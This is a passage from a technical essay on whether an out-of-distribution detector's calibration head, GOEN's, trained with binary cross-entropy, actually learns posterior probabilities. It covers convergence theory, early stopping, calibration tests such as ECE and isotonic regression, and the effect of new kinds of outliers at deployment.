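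Zhang and colleagues limit the logit and let the limit rise slowly with $n$. If $\eta=1$ and the logit can't exceed $F$, the lowest possible excess loss is $\log(1+e^{-F})$, which is less than $e^{-F}$. At the smallest limit they allow, $F=\frac{\beta}{d+\beta}\log n$, this is less than $n^{-\beta/(\beta+d)}$. The excess loss from the limit therefore shrinks at least as fast as the bound on the total excess risk. The upper end of the permitted range keeps the loss from any one example to the order of $\log n$, so a few confident mistakes can't dominate the average.

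An earlier analysis shows how extreme logits slow down estimation. Its bound contains a constant that grows with the largest absolute logit of the ideal head and the heads in the class. The constant is about 42 if all these logits lie within ±2.94, and about 20,000 if they can reach ±9.2. If some ideal logits are infinite, no finite constant works.

GOEN's soft targets keep the ideal logit finite, between −2.94 and 2.94, but a head can still memorise the labels of individual images.

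### Training that stops early

The rates above are for a network that minimises the average loss exactly. Minimising a neural network's loss is a non-convex problem, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that researchers haven't fully studied how to train networks in which most weights must be zero. Ray uses Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, for at most 20 epochs, which is about 800 steps if the head uses the paper's usual batch size of 128. The paper doesn't show how close this training comes to the lowest training loss. Fitting the head from several random starting points and running some of the fits for longer would give some indication.

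Ji and colleagues prove convergence for networks that people could in principle train. They fix the output weights of a ReLU network with one hidden layer at random, train the input weights by gradient descent with BCE for a limited number of steps, and keep the version with the lowest training loss. For bounded inputs and any posterior, the head's output converges to $\eta$ in mean square as the sample, the width and the number of steps grow together. Their bound on the excess risk has the same three parts as before, with an idealised network of infinite width as the benchmark for the approximation error.

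One version of the theorem requires a width of $n^{20/3}$ and $\sqrt n/8$ training steps. For 12,000 examples, this is about $10^{27}$ hidden units and 13 steps. These values were chosen to make the proof work for every possible posterior, and the paper also shows that much smaller networks are enough when the classes are easy to separate. Still, the theorem doesn't apply to a head with layers of 64 and 32 units trained for 800 steps with Adam.

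Stopping early matters most when the head could fit the training labels perfectly. Wu and colleagues study this case in logistic regression with at least as many dimensions as examples. The true probabilities in their model are not close to 0 or 1, so the classes overlap. But with so many dimensions, some linear rule always separates the training examples. Scaling up its weights reduces the training loss, so gradient descent keeps increasing the size of the weights forever while their direction converges.

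If training continues indefinitely, every output approaches 0 or 1. Where the true probability is 0.7, the squared error then approaches at least 0.09. Wu and colleagues prove that the error of the probabilities doesn't vanish and that the expected BCE grows without bound, because some new examples fall on the wrong side of the boundary and the loss on each of them grows with the weights. If training stops at the right time, both the excess risk and the error of the probabilities go to zero as the sample grows. In a simulation with 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 examples, the excess risk was small at a suitable stopping time and then rose as training continued.

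The right stopping time in their theorem depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice. It is roughly the first step at which the training loss falls to that of the true model or a simplified version of it. After that, further training can lower the loss only by fitting noise. Early stopping works much like a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Wu and colleagues prove that, when stopping times are suitably matched to penalty strengths, the ratio of the lengths of the two weight vectors is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees.

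GOEN's head is much safer, with three features and 12,000 examples. Its AUROC of 0.937 on held-out house numbers suggests that the two classes overlap and would be hard to separate in the training data with a smooth function of three scores. But neither theorem uses Ray's stopping rule, which picks the point with the largest gap between average outputs, so neither implies that GOEN stops at a good time.

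### Fitting every label

Having few features doesn't make it safe to fit every label. Ji and colleagues consider rules on one feature that fit every training label and, whenever two neighbouring examples have the same label, give that label to everything between them. They prove that such a rule can't converge to the best possible error rate when the labels are noisy.

Suppose that $\eta=0.8$ throughout some region, so the best decision there is always "ID". Two neighbouring examples are both outliers with probability 0.04, and the rule then labels everything between them an outlier. It misclassifies about 80% of new inputs between them, compared with about 20% for always answering "ID". These errors add at least $0.04\times0.6=0.024$ to the error rate in the region. More data makes the gaps smaller, but the share of gaps with an outlier at both ends stays at 4%.

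Copying the label of the nearest training example is a rule of this kind. Its error rate in the region is 32%, because it is wrong whenever the nearest example and the new input have different labels. Ji and colleagues note that averaging the labels of about $\log n$ neighbours is enough to restore convergence. For 12,000 examples, that is about nine neighbours.

They prove this only for one dimension, and note that some rules that fit every label improve as the number of dimensions grows. They also don't show that neural networks trained to the end behave like these simple rules. GOEN's three features are closer to their one-dimensional setting than to one with thousands of dimensions, so there is little reason to expect memorising the labels to be harmless. A developer can check for memorisation by comparing the BCE on the training images with the BCE on held-out images from the same mixture.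 The two are almost equal when the head has learned little noise.

Some theoretical results for BCE concern only classification decisions. Kim and colleagues show that a ReLU network trained with BCE quickly approaches the lowest possible error rate if $\eta$ is close to 0 or 1 for most inputs and few inputs lie near the decision boundary. As evidence for the first condition, they trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 and found that most of its estimated probabilities were very close to 0 or 1. This is weak evidence, because an overconfident network would also produce such estimates, and Ji and colleagues cite experiments and theory in which networks trained with BCE are overconfident. Even if the condition holds, a low error rate requires only that $u$ is on the correct side of one half.

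### The limit for a head of fixed size

Suppose now that the developers keep the same small network and collect ever more data. The estimation error goes to zero, and if the optimiser succeeds, the excess risk approaches the approximation error. Since the excess risk is the average KL divergence from $\eta$ to $u$, the head approaches

$$u_{\mathcal F}=\arg\min_{u\in\mathcal F}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\eta(m)\,\|\,u(m))\big],$$

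the head in the class that is closest to the posterior on average. It equals $\eta$ only if the class contains $\eta$.

The closest head can still be far from the true probability. Suppose that inputs have a single feature $x$, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and has a standard deviation of 1 for ID inputs and 3 for outliers. In a balanced mixture, the true log odds are $\log 3-\tfrac{4}{9}x^2$, but a logistic regression on $x$ can only produce log odds of the form $a+bx$. The best slope is 0 because both distributions are symmetric around 0, and the best intercept is 0 because the mixture is balanced, so the closest head gives every input a probability of 1/2.

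| $x$ | True posterior | Limit with input $x$ | Limit with inputs $x$ and $x^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.5 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0.658 | 0.5 | 0.658 |
| 3 | 0.052 | 0.5 | 0.052 |

The first regression converges quickly, but to a head that gives the same output for every input. Adding $x^2$ as a feature lets the head represent the true posterior, and the same procedure then converges to it. The first regression fails because its head cannot represent the true posterior, not because information was lost, since $x$ determines $x^2$.

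The set of functions that a fixed neural network can produce isn't convex, so two different heads may be tied for closest to $\eta$. The excess risk still converges, but the fitted head may be near one of them in one training run and near the other in the next.

Under suitable conditions on the features, Wu and colleagues' bound on the expected loss after early stopping also holds when the true log odds aren't linear. The benchmark is then the best linear model, and the bound no longer implies that the probabilities are accurate.

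Developers can test for both problems. If they fit GOEN's head to 1,500, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 images and the held-out BCE has stopped falling by 12,000, more data of the same kind is unlikely to help. If a larger network with the same three inputs then has a clearly lower held-out BCE, the original network was too small or poorly trained. If several quite different models agree, the head is probably close to $\eta(m)$ for the training mixture. Ray reports neither experiment. He reports five complete runs of an earlier version of GOEN, with average AUROCs from 0.921 to 0.945, but each run retrained the whole network, so the spread doesn't show how much the head alone varies.

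### Where the head converges

In all of these theorems, convergence means that the average error over the training mixture goes to zero. Ji and colleagues state it as convergence of the mean squared error, and Zhang and colleagues bound the excess risk averaged over both inputs and training samples. Neither result gives a guarantee for a single input, but a small average error means that large errors must be rare. If the root-mean-square error is 0.022, as for the binned head at 12,000 examples, at most 5% of the mixture can have an error above 0.1.

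Convergence also doesn't determine the head's output at feature values that never occur in the training mixture, since a larger sample from the same mixture has no examples there either. The output at those values depends on how the network extrapolates. Far enough from the data, a ReLU network's logit changes linearly along any straight line, so the output approaches 0 or 1 unless the logit is constant in that direction.

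## Can the head be calibrated without having learned the posterior?

A head that outputs the same value for every input can be perfectly calibrated, even though it can't distinguish a CIFAR-10 image from random noise. If it always outputs 0.5 on a balanced mixture of ID and OOD inputs, then half of the inputs that get 0.5 are ID, as calibration requires.

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, characterise all calibrated heads. A head is perfectly calibrated exactly when it sorts inputs into groups by some rule and gives each group its true share of ID examples. Putting all inputs in one group gives the constant, and giving every value of $m$ its own group gives the posterior $\eta(m)$. There are five ways to group the three distance bands, so five heads are perfectly calibrated on the balanced mixture:

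| Groups | Outputs for near, middle, far | AUROC | BCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| all separate (the posterior) | 0.875, 0.455, 0.077 | 0.868 | 0.428 |
| middle with far | 0.875, 0.250, 0.250 | 0.800 | 0.488 |
| near with middle | 0.704, 0.704, 0.077 | 0.775 | 0.498 |
| near with far | 0.517, 0.455, 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.692 |
| all together | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.693 |

The fourth head even ranks far inputs as more ID-like than middle ones. A calibration test can't distinguish any of these heads from the posterior, because they differ only in grouping loss.

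The implication does hold in the other direction. Let $c(u)$ be the share of ID examples among inputs with output $u$. The mean squared error of the head's probabilities splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta-u)^2\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(c(u)-u)^2\big]}_{\text{miscalibration}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta-c(u))^2\big]}_{\text{grouping}}.$$

Calibration error is one part of a head's excess risk, so a head with a small excess risk must be close to calibrated. A calibration test measures only that part.

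### When does minimising BCE give calibration?

A head can be perfectly calibrated even when its outputs are far from the posterior. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) work out when this happens in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* They start from the fact that, under a strictly proper loss, a head is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its output would lower its expected loss. This is because, among inputs with the same output, the expected loss is lowest when that output equals the fraction of them that are ID.

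This fact allows adjustments that jump abruptly between neighbouring outputs, which a network can't be expected to make. It also depends on a very strict definition of calibration. Suppose the features separate the two groups perfectly, but the head outputs only 0.501 for ID inputs and 0.499 for outliers. By that definition the head is badly miscalibrated, since all the inputs with output 0.501 are ID. But moving every output by 0.001, to 0.5, would make it perfectly calibrated.

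Błasiok and colleagues therefore consider only 1-Lipschitz functions, whose value never changes by more than their input does. They measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error,

$$\mathrm{smCE}(u)=\sup_h\;\mathbb{E}\big[(t-u)\,h(u)\big],$$

where $h$ ranges over 1-Lipschitz functions of the output with values between −1 and 1. If the head is 0.1 too low for every input, then $h=1$ gives an error of 0.1. If it is too low at high outputs and too high at low ones, an increasing $h$ detects the pattern. For the head with outputs 0.501 and 0.499, the smooth error is only 0.0005.

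The second quantity is the post-processing gap, which is how much a gentle adjustment could lower the Brier score:

$$\mathrm{pGap}(u)=\mathbb{E}\big[(t-u)^2\big]-\inf_h\;\mathbb{E}\big[(t-u-h(u))^2\big].$$

Here $h$ is again 1-Lipschitz, and the adjusted output $u+h(u)$ must stay between 0 and 1. The main theorem is that for every head and every mixture,

$$\mathrm{smCE}(u)^2\;\le\;\mathrm{pGap}(u)\;\le\;2\,\mathrm{smCE}(u).$$

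A head is close to calibrated exactly when no gentle adjustment of its output would lower the loss by much. This can be true even if the loss is far from the lowest possible.

For example, in the three-band case, an ideal head trained on GOEN's soft targets gives $1-s$ values of 0.838, 0.459 and 0.119, while the true shares are 0.875, 0.455 and 0.077. Undoing the soft targets is a permitted adjustment and lowers the Brier score by 0.00115, which is the whole gap. The smooth error is 0.010, so by the theorem the gap lies between 0.0001 and 0.021.

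For BCE, the adjustment has to act on the logit. Suppose the true probabilities for two equally common inputs are 0.1 and 0.9, and a head outputs almost exactly 0 and 1. Its smooth error is about 0.05, but its BCE grows without limit as the outputs approach 0 and 1, so adjusting the probabilities directly could lower the BCE by any amount. Błasiok and colleagues limit the adjustment to a 1-Lipschitz change of at most 4 in the logit. If no such change lowers the BCE by more than $\delta$, the smooth error is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. For $\delta=0.001$, the bound is about 0.022.

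These theorems concern the expected loss over the whole mixture. A head that has memorised its training labels has a loss near zero on those examples, so no adjustment can reduce it much, but the head can still be badly miscalibrated on new examples. The paper uses this difference between training loss and expected loss to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers, which fitted small training sets completely, was poorly calibrated.

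### A miscalibrated logistic regression

Logistic regression can be poorly calibrated even though it minimises BCE. Błasiok and colleagues show this with two overlapping uniform distributions, disproving the claim in the user guide of the machine learning library scikit-learn that logistic regression is well calibrated by default. In the terms used here, half of the inputs are ID, with a single feature $x$ spread evenly over $[-1,3]$, and the other half are outliers, with $x$ spread evenly over $[-3,1]$. The posterior is 0 below −1, 0.5 in the overlap and 1 above 1.

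Logistic regression can only output $\sigma(a+bx)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. By symmetry the best intercept is 0, and the best slope is about 1.45.

| $x$ | Output of the best logistic regression | True share of ID |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| just below 1 | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 |

The output is off by 0.12 on average. A constant output of 0.5 is also a logistic regression, with a slope of 0, and it is perfectly calibrated, but its BCE is 0.693, compared with 0.424 for the sloped curve and 0.347 for the posterior. Minimising BCE therefore moves the fit away from a calibrated head, because the information gained about the easy inputs lowers BCE more than the resulting miscalibration in the overlap raises it.

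The BCE falls to 0.382 if we set every logit between −0.9 and 0.9 to zero and double the other logits' distance from that interval. But this adjustment is nonlinear, so logistic regression can't produce it.

In the earlier example with two normal distributions of different widths, the best logistic regression on $x$ was the constant 0.5, which is calibrated but uninformative. With the same kind of head and the same loss, the limit can instead be informative but miscalibrated.

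Lee and colleagues' detector ends in a logistic regression and could have either problem. Training a linear head only shifts and rescales its logit, so it can remove only the errors that these two changes fix. With an unpenalised intercept, for example, the average output on the training data equals the share of ID examples, even if the individual outputs are wrong. The uniform example would pass a check of this average, because its average output is exactly 0.5.

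A network with hidden layers can adjust its logit nonlinearly. Błasiok and colleagues argue that if adding another layer wouldn't lower a network's expected loss, the network must be nearly calibrated, since the extra layer could have corrected any larger miscalibration. They prove a version of this for networks trained to minimise the Brier score plus $\lambda$ times a measure of the network's complexity. If the class of networks contains every gentle adjustment of its members, and an adjustment adds at most one unit of complexity, the minimiser's smooth calibration error is at most $\sqrt\lambda$. They describe the connection to ordinary training as heuristic.

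GOEN's head can probably reproduce most adjustments that would matter. But the argument applies to the loss that training minimises. Ray uses soft targets and stops training when the gap between average scores is largest, so at best the head is calibrated to the softened labels.

### What can a sample certify?

The most ambitious guarantee developers could seek from held-out data is an interval around $\eta(m)$ for each new input. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, considers intervals that contain the true probability for at least 95% of new inputs, whatever the distribution. She proves that if no single feature value has positive probability, the average length of such intervals can't shrink to zero as the sample grows, unless the true probabilities are all 0 or 1. If the true probability is 0.9 everywhere, the average length is at least 0.75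 for any sample size.

A second mixture could have a posterior of 1 at 90% of feature values and 0 at the rest, with the two kinds scattered too finely for any sample to reveal the pattern. No two examples share the same features, so a sample from this mixture looks just like one from the first. An interval that is valid for both mixtures has to include 0.9 in case the first is real, and it usually has to reach 0 or 1 in case the second is. Assuming that $\eta$ is smooth rules out the second mixture, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption, as do the convergence rates for neural networks.

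Calibration is a weaker requirement than learning the posterior, because it concerns only the share of ID examples among inputs with the same output. But a continuous output almost never repeats either, so the same difficulty arises. Gupta and colleagues prove that Platt scaling and temperature scaling can't guarantee calibration for every distribution and every original score, even with unlimited data. Both are strictly increasing functions of the original score, so inputs with different scores still get different outputs. At 95% confidence, any bound on their calibration error that holds for every distribution and score must be at least 0.225. This is a worst-case result and doesn't imply that Platt scaling works badly on real data. Gupta and colleagues conjecture that the same limit applies to any parametric recalibration method with a continuous output.

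Smooth calibration error partly avoids the problem because Lipschitz functions can't assign very different values to nearly equal outputs. Błasiok and colleagues cite methods that estimate it from a sample to within a quadratic factor.

Binning avoids it more simply. If we round the head's output to one of ten values, many examples share each value, and we can estimate the fraction of them that are ID from a sample. Suppose 200 held-out examples fall in one bin and 180 of them are ID. The estimate is 0.90, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1/200}=0.021$, so an approximate 95% interval is 0.90 ± 0.04.

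That interval relies on a normal approximation. Gupta and colleagues give a bound that holds exactly for every sample size and distribution, which here yields 0.90 ± 0.12 for a single bin. If the developers want the intervals for ten bins to hold simultaneously, this bin's interval widens to ± 0.17. Most of the extra width comes from ensuring that the bound never fails more often than its stated rate.

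Even the narrower interval doesn't show that inputs in the bin belong above the hospital's cutoff of 0.95. Narrowing it to ± 0.01 would take about 3,500 examples in that bin. The interval also doesn't measure any grouping loss within the bin.

Each bin also needs enough examples. If ten bins have equal width, some may be nearly empty, since many heads produce outputs mostly near 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues recommend using a small part of the held-out data to choose boundaries that put equal numbers of inputs in each bin, and the rest to estimate the shares. With a fixed number of bins, the guaranteed bound on the error then goes to zero as the sample grows.

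### How to test a head

The test examples must be new to both the head and the network, and they must come from the mixture whose posterior the head is supposed to estimate. Developers sort the examples into bins by the head's output and plot each bin's share of ID examples against its average output. This plot is a reliability diagram, and a calibrated head's points lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling noise. Points above the diagonal mean the head's estimates of the probability of being ID are too low.

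The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average distance from the diagonal weighted by bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{share of ID in bin } b-\text{average output in bin } b\big|.$$

Standard code for classifiers compares accuracy with the confidence in the predicted class, which can hide errors in a two-class problem. Suppose the head outputs 0.8 for half of the inputs and 0.2 for the other half, and that 90% of the first group and 30% of the second are ID. Both outputs are 0.1 too low. But the confidence in the predicted class is 0.8 for every input, and the average accuracy is also 0.8 (90% in the first group and 70% in the second), so the ECE for the predicted class is zero.

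ECE depends on the choice of bins and is sensitive to small test sets, as Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* Sampling noise biases the estimate upward, because the absolute value turns every chance deviation into a positive error. With 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated head with outputs near 0.8 has an average ECE of about 0.04 on 1,000 examples and 0.009 on 20,000. Wide bins bias the estimate downward, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. In the example with two uniform distributions, two bins divided at 0.5 give an ECE of 0.05, although the average error is 0.12. To estimate the upward bias, one can draw artificial labels using the head's own outputs as probabilities and recalculate the ECE.

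Held-out BCE and the Brier score need no bins, but they combine the loss from miscalibration with the loss that even a perfect head would have. Recalibration can separate the two. One method, isotonic regression, fits the non-decreasing function of the head's output that predicts the ID labels with the lowest squared error. If four groups of equal size, sorted by output, have ID shares of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, it merges the two that are out of order and returns 0.2, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.9. Developers can fit this function on half of the held-out data, then compare the loss on the other half with and without it. A clear drop shows that the head was miscalibrated.

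For the two uniform distributions, isotonic regression would approach the correct steps of 0, 0.5 and 1 with enough data, and the BCE would fall from 0.424 to 0.347, so all of the excess BCE was due to miscalibration.

The impossibility result for Platt scaling doesn't cover isotonic regression, because isotonic regression can map different scores to the same output. It would also undo GOEN's soft targets without needing their values, since $1-s$ increases with $\eta$. If the highest-scoring examples used to fit it are all ID, it returns exactly 1 for scores in that range, and a single later outlier there makes the BCE infinite. Keeping the outputs slightly inside 0 and 1 prevents this.

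### The test that GOEN lacks

Ray evaluates GOEN's OOD scores with AUROC, and his protocol lists three other measures: the area under the precision-recall curve, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, and the accuracy at the best threshold. All four depend only on how the scores rank the inputs. His calibration measures concern only the ten-class predictions on CIFAR-10. An earlier version of GOEN has an ECE of 0.036 on that task, but the results table gives no calibration figures for the final version. The experiments therefore support the claim that the head ranks inputs well, but they don't test whether its output is a probability.

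This division of measures is common. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026) reports ECE, log-likelihood and Brier score for class predictions, but AUROC and a false positive rate for OOD detection. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) is about calibration, but it evaluates OOD detection with AUROC, a false positive rate and the lowest achievable error rate. These OOD measures make sense if the task is only to flag outliers. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) shows that the best detector thresholds the density ratio $q/p$, and any increasing function of that ratio would work equally well.

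*phepy* (2025), a set of visual benchmarks for OOD detectors, measures the calibration of ID and OOD scores. One of its detectors combines an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, with the Mahalanobis distance of the reconstruction error. This detector had an AUROC of 1, but its scores were clearly underconfident. Training with weighted synthetic outliers made the calibration almost perfect but lowered the AUROC slightly, so a developer choosing by AUROC alone would have picked the worse-calibrated version.

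Ray could run the same kind of test with data he already uses for evaluation. Combining the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with 5,000 of the held-out house-number images and 5,000 noise images would reproduce the balanced training mixture. With twenty bins of 1,000 images, the standard error of the in-distribution share in each bin would be below 0.016.

Because of the soft targets, even an ideal head's values of $1-s$ would give points on a line slightly steeper than the diagonal. The noise images alone should make this visible, since they are a quarter of the mixture and an ideal head would assign a value of about 0.05 to nearly all of them. If the points lay on that line, undoing the soft targets would give calibrated probabilities for this mixture. Points elsewhere would mean that the head had not learned the posterior, even if its AUROC were high.

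## What happens when the outliers met in use are not those of training?

A head can match the posterior of its training mixture exactly, pass every test on that mixture and still give wrong probabilities in use, because the deployment mixture may contain other outliers. Suppose that the ID density $p$ and the prior $\pi$ stay the same and only the outlier density changes, from $q_{\text{train}}$ to $q_{\text{deploy}}$. Both $p$ and $\pi$ then cancel when we subtract one logit from the other:

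$$\operatorname{logit}\eta_{\text{deploy}}(m)-\operatorname{logit}\eta_{\text{train}}(m)=\log\frac{q_{\text{train}}(m)}{q_{\text{deploy}}(m)}.$$

A user would have to add this amount to the head's logit to get the right answer. Where the deployment outliers are ten times as dense as the training outliers, the head's odds that an input is ID are ten times too high. The ratio can take any positive value, so the error in the logit has no upper limit. More training data doesn't shrink the error, because it only brings the head closer to $\eta_{\text{train}}$. The correction also differs from input to input, unlike the correction for a new prior.

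In this example, the head uses a single feature $m$, with a balanced mixture of ID inputs and outliers. The feature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both groups, with mean 0 for ID inputs and 4 for the training outliers. The ideal head's logit is therefore $8-4m$. The table compares its output with the true posterior for two other groups of outliers, which also have standard deviation 1.

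| $m$ | Head's output | Posterior if outliers have mean 1 | Posterior if outliers have mean −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.0003 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.378 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.182 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.029 | 1.000 |

At $m=1$, the head assigns a 0.98 probability of being ID to inputs that are more likely to be outliers. At $m=-4$, it puts the chance of an outlier at about 4 in 100 billion, although only one ID example in 32,000 lies that far out. That estimate is the correct posterior for the training mixture, because training outliers are far rarer there than ID examples.

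Even a small share of new outliers can lead to bad decisions. Suppose that 90% of the deployment outliers resemble those of training and 10% have mean 1. At $m=1$ the density of the new kind is 90 times that of the old, so the true posterior is 0.846 instead of 0.982. The hospital's software would read such a scan automatically, at an expected cost of 15 units, although a doctor could read it for 5.

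If a share $\varepsilon$ of the outliers met in use is new, the density of outliers in deployment is everywhere at least $1-\varepsilon$ times their density in training. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the head's odds that an input is ID can therefore be too low by a factor of at most 1.11, but they can be too high by any factor.

### How much can the loss change?

For a fixed head $u$, the expected Brier loss is $\pi$ times its average on ID examples plus $1-\pi$ times the average of $u^2$ on outliers. Only the second part depends on which outliers the mixture contains:

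$$R_{\text{deploy}}(u)-R_{\text{train}}(u)=(1-\pi)\int u(m)^2\,\big(q_{\text{deploy}}(m)-q_{\text{train}}(m)\big)\,dm.$$

Since $u^2$ lies between 0 and 1, the absolute value of the integral is at most the total variation distance. This distance is half the integral of $|q_{\text{deploy}}-q_{\text{train}}|$ and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The Brier loss therefore changes by at most $1-\pi$ times the total variation distance.

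In the normal example with deployment outliers of mean 1, the distance is 0.866, so the loss can rise by at most 0.433. It rises by about 0.37, from 0.02 to 0.39. A head that ignores the input and always outputs 0.5 would do better in this deployment, with a Brier loss of 0.25.

BCE has no such bound, because the penalty $-\log(1-u)$ for an outlier grows without limit as $u$ approaches 1. If 1% of the training outliers move to $m=-4$, where the head's logit is 24, the Brier loss rises by at most 0.005, but the BCE rises by $0.5\times0.01\times24=0.12$. If the same 1% move to $m=-24$ instead, the BCE rises by 0.52. When all the outliers have mean 1, the head's BCE is about 2.25, compared with 0.06 on the training mixture and 0.69 for a constant prediction of 0.5.

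Limiting the outputs to between 0.05 and 0.95 restores a bound, since BCE can then change by at most $2.94\,(1-\pi)$ times the total variation distance. GOEN's soft targets encourage outputs in this range on the training mixture, but don't guarantee them for features absent from that mixture.

### Where the training mixture has no examples

The normal densities in the example are positive everywhere, so the ideal head has a definite output at every $m$. In a real sample, some regions contain no data, and the head's output there depends on how the fitted network extrapolates.

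Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, explain why a ReLU network's outputs become extreme far from the training data. The network divides its input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and its outputs before the final sigmoid or softmax are linear within each region. If we move from the origin in one direction, we eventually enter a region that we never leave, and from there the outputs change at a constant rate. Unless two classes have the same linear part in some region, the probability of one class approaches 1 in almost every direction.

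Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network to which this exception applies. They add that dividing the logits by a temperature doesn't help, because a quantity that grows without limit still does so when divided by a constant.

Whether the head approaches 0 or 1 outside the training data depends on its slope at the edge of that data. In the example, ID inputs are on the left and training outliers on the right, so a fitted head would probably continue towards 1 on the left. Outliers with mean −4 would then get the highest ID probabilities.

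The theorem requires an unbounded input space, as Hein and colleagues point out. GOEN's three features are bounded, so inputs to its head can't be infinitely far from the training data. But some regions within the bounds may still contain no training data. For example, an image could have a large Mahalanobis distance but a high cosine similarity and low entropy, if its vector departs from a class mean in a direction where ID vectors hardly vary. If house numbers and noise rarely produce this combination, the head has few examples from which to learn the right output for it.

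Radial basis function (RBF) networks extrapolate differently. Each training example contributes a bump that fades with distance, so all outputs approach zero and the classes become equally likely far from the training data. Hein and colleagues give a formula for the distance beyond which the class probabilities are within a chosen margin of equal. With two classes, bumps of the form $e^{-r^2}$ at distance $r$, and weights whose differences between the two classes add up to 10, each class has a probability between 0.45 and 0.55 for every input more than 2.16 from all training examples.

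*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the ReLU network and adds an extra class that comes to dominate the original classes as inputs move away from the data.

An output near 0.5 is no closer to being the true posterior, which still depends on the deployment outliers. It does make the hospital's software send the scan to a doctor, which is sensible for an input unlike anything in training. But neither method helps with outliers whose features resemble those of ID inputs, such as those at $m=1$ in the example.

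### Can any method cope with every kind of outlier?

No head can give correct probabilities for every set of outliers it might meet in use. Suppose a developer has the same training data for two hospitals, but the outliers have mean 4 in one and mean 1 in the other. Because the training data are the same, the head must give the same output at $m=1$ in both. The correct values are 0.98 and 0.38 respectively, so any output is wrong by at least 0.30 in one of the hospitals.

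A developer might settle for correct decisions. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when this is possible. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), covers both decisions and AUROC. In their setting, an algorithm is trained on labelled ID examples but no outliers, and returns a rule that either assigns an input to an ID class or rejects it. Detection is learnable for a family of distributions if the algorithm's expected loss approaches that of the best available rule, at a rate that holds for the whole family.

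The theorems still apply to a calibration head trained on outliers if developers choose a fixed collection of them without knowing the deployment outliers. The collection is then the same whatever the deployment outliers turn out to be, so we can treat it as part of the algorithm.

Fang and colleagues first derive a necessary condition. For every prior, the lowest achievable loss on the mixture must equal the weighted average of the lowest losses on ID inputs alone and on outliers alone. This means that a single rule must be nearly the best for ID inputs and also nearly the best for outliers.

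Overlap between the two groups usually makes this impossible. In the example with three distance bands, accepting everything makes no errors on ID inputs, and rejecting everything makes none on outliers, so the lowest achievable error rate on each group alone is zero. But no rule has an error rate below 20% on the balanced mixture. The best rule accepts only the near band when half of the inputs are ID, and all three bands when 99% are. ID examples contain no information about which prior applies, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing between these rules.

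If the family contains all distributions, detection is therefore not learnable with any class of rules that offers a real choice about which inputs to reject. Fang and colleagues then consider only distributions in which ID inputs and outliers never overlap. Detection is still not learnable if three conditions hold:

- for every input, some rule in the class rejects it;
- there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept as ID;
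- the class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way.

Neural networks of fixed size with the usual activation functions generally have a finite VC dimension. This normally guarantees learnability in ordinary classification, but it isn't enough in out-of-distribution detection. One intuitive reason is that a finite sample can leave most of the possible ID inputs unseen. The algorithm must then decide about inputs that could be ID under one pair of ID and outlier distributions and outliers under another, and its examples may look the same in both cases.

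Fang and colleagues prove similar negative results for AUROC, which measures ranking and doesn't depend on the prior. When ID inputs and outliers never overlap, a class of scores that can rank any chosen input lowest still fails if its pairwise comparisons have VC dimension $d$ and there are at least $(28d+14)\log(14d+7)$ possible inputs. For $d=10$, that is only about 1,470 inputs.

Detection becomes learnable under more restrictive assumptions. One positive result requires a finite number of possible inputs and no overlap between the ID and OOD distributions. It applies when there is one ID class and the hypothesis class contains a rule that accepts every input and, for each input, a rule that rejects it. Detection is then learnable exactly when the hypothesis class contains every possible rule, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. The corresponding result for AUROC requires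 the hypothesis class to contain a perfect ranking for every pair of distributions. Digital images technically satisfy the finiteness condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10, so a guarantee that depends on this number has little practical use.

Another result is closer to a real project, which has only a few ID datasets. If the number of ID distributions is finite and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each ID distribution, a single rule can come arbitrarily close to the best achievable loss on ID inputs and on every permitted kind of outlier at once. The excess loss can then shrink almost as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. The condition is plausible if all permitted outliers are obviously different from the ID images, as in Fang and colleagues' example of clearly different labels and styles. It is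 much less plausible if the ID classes include dogs and the outliers may include new breeds of dog.

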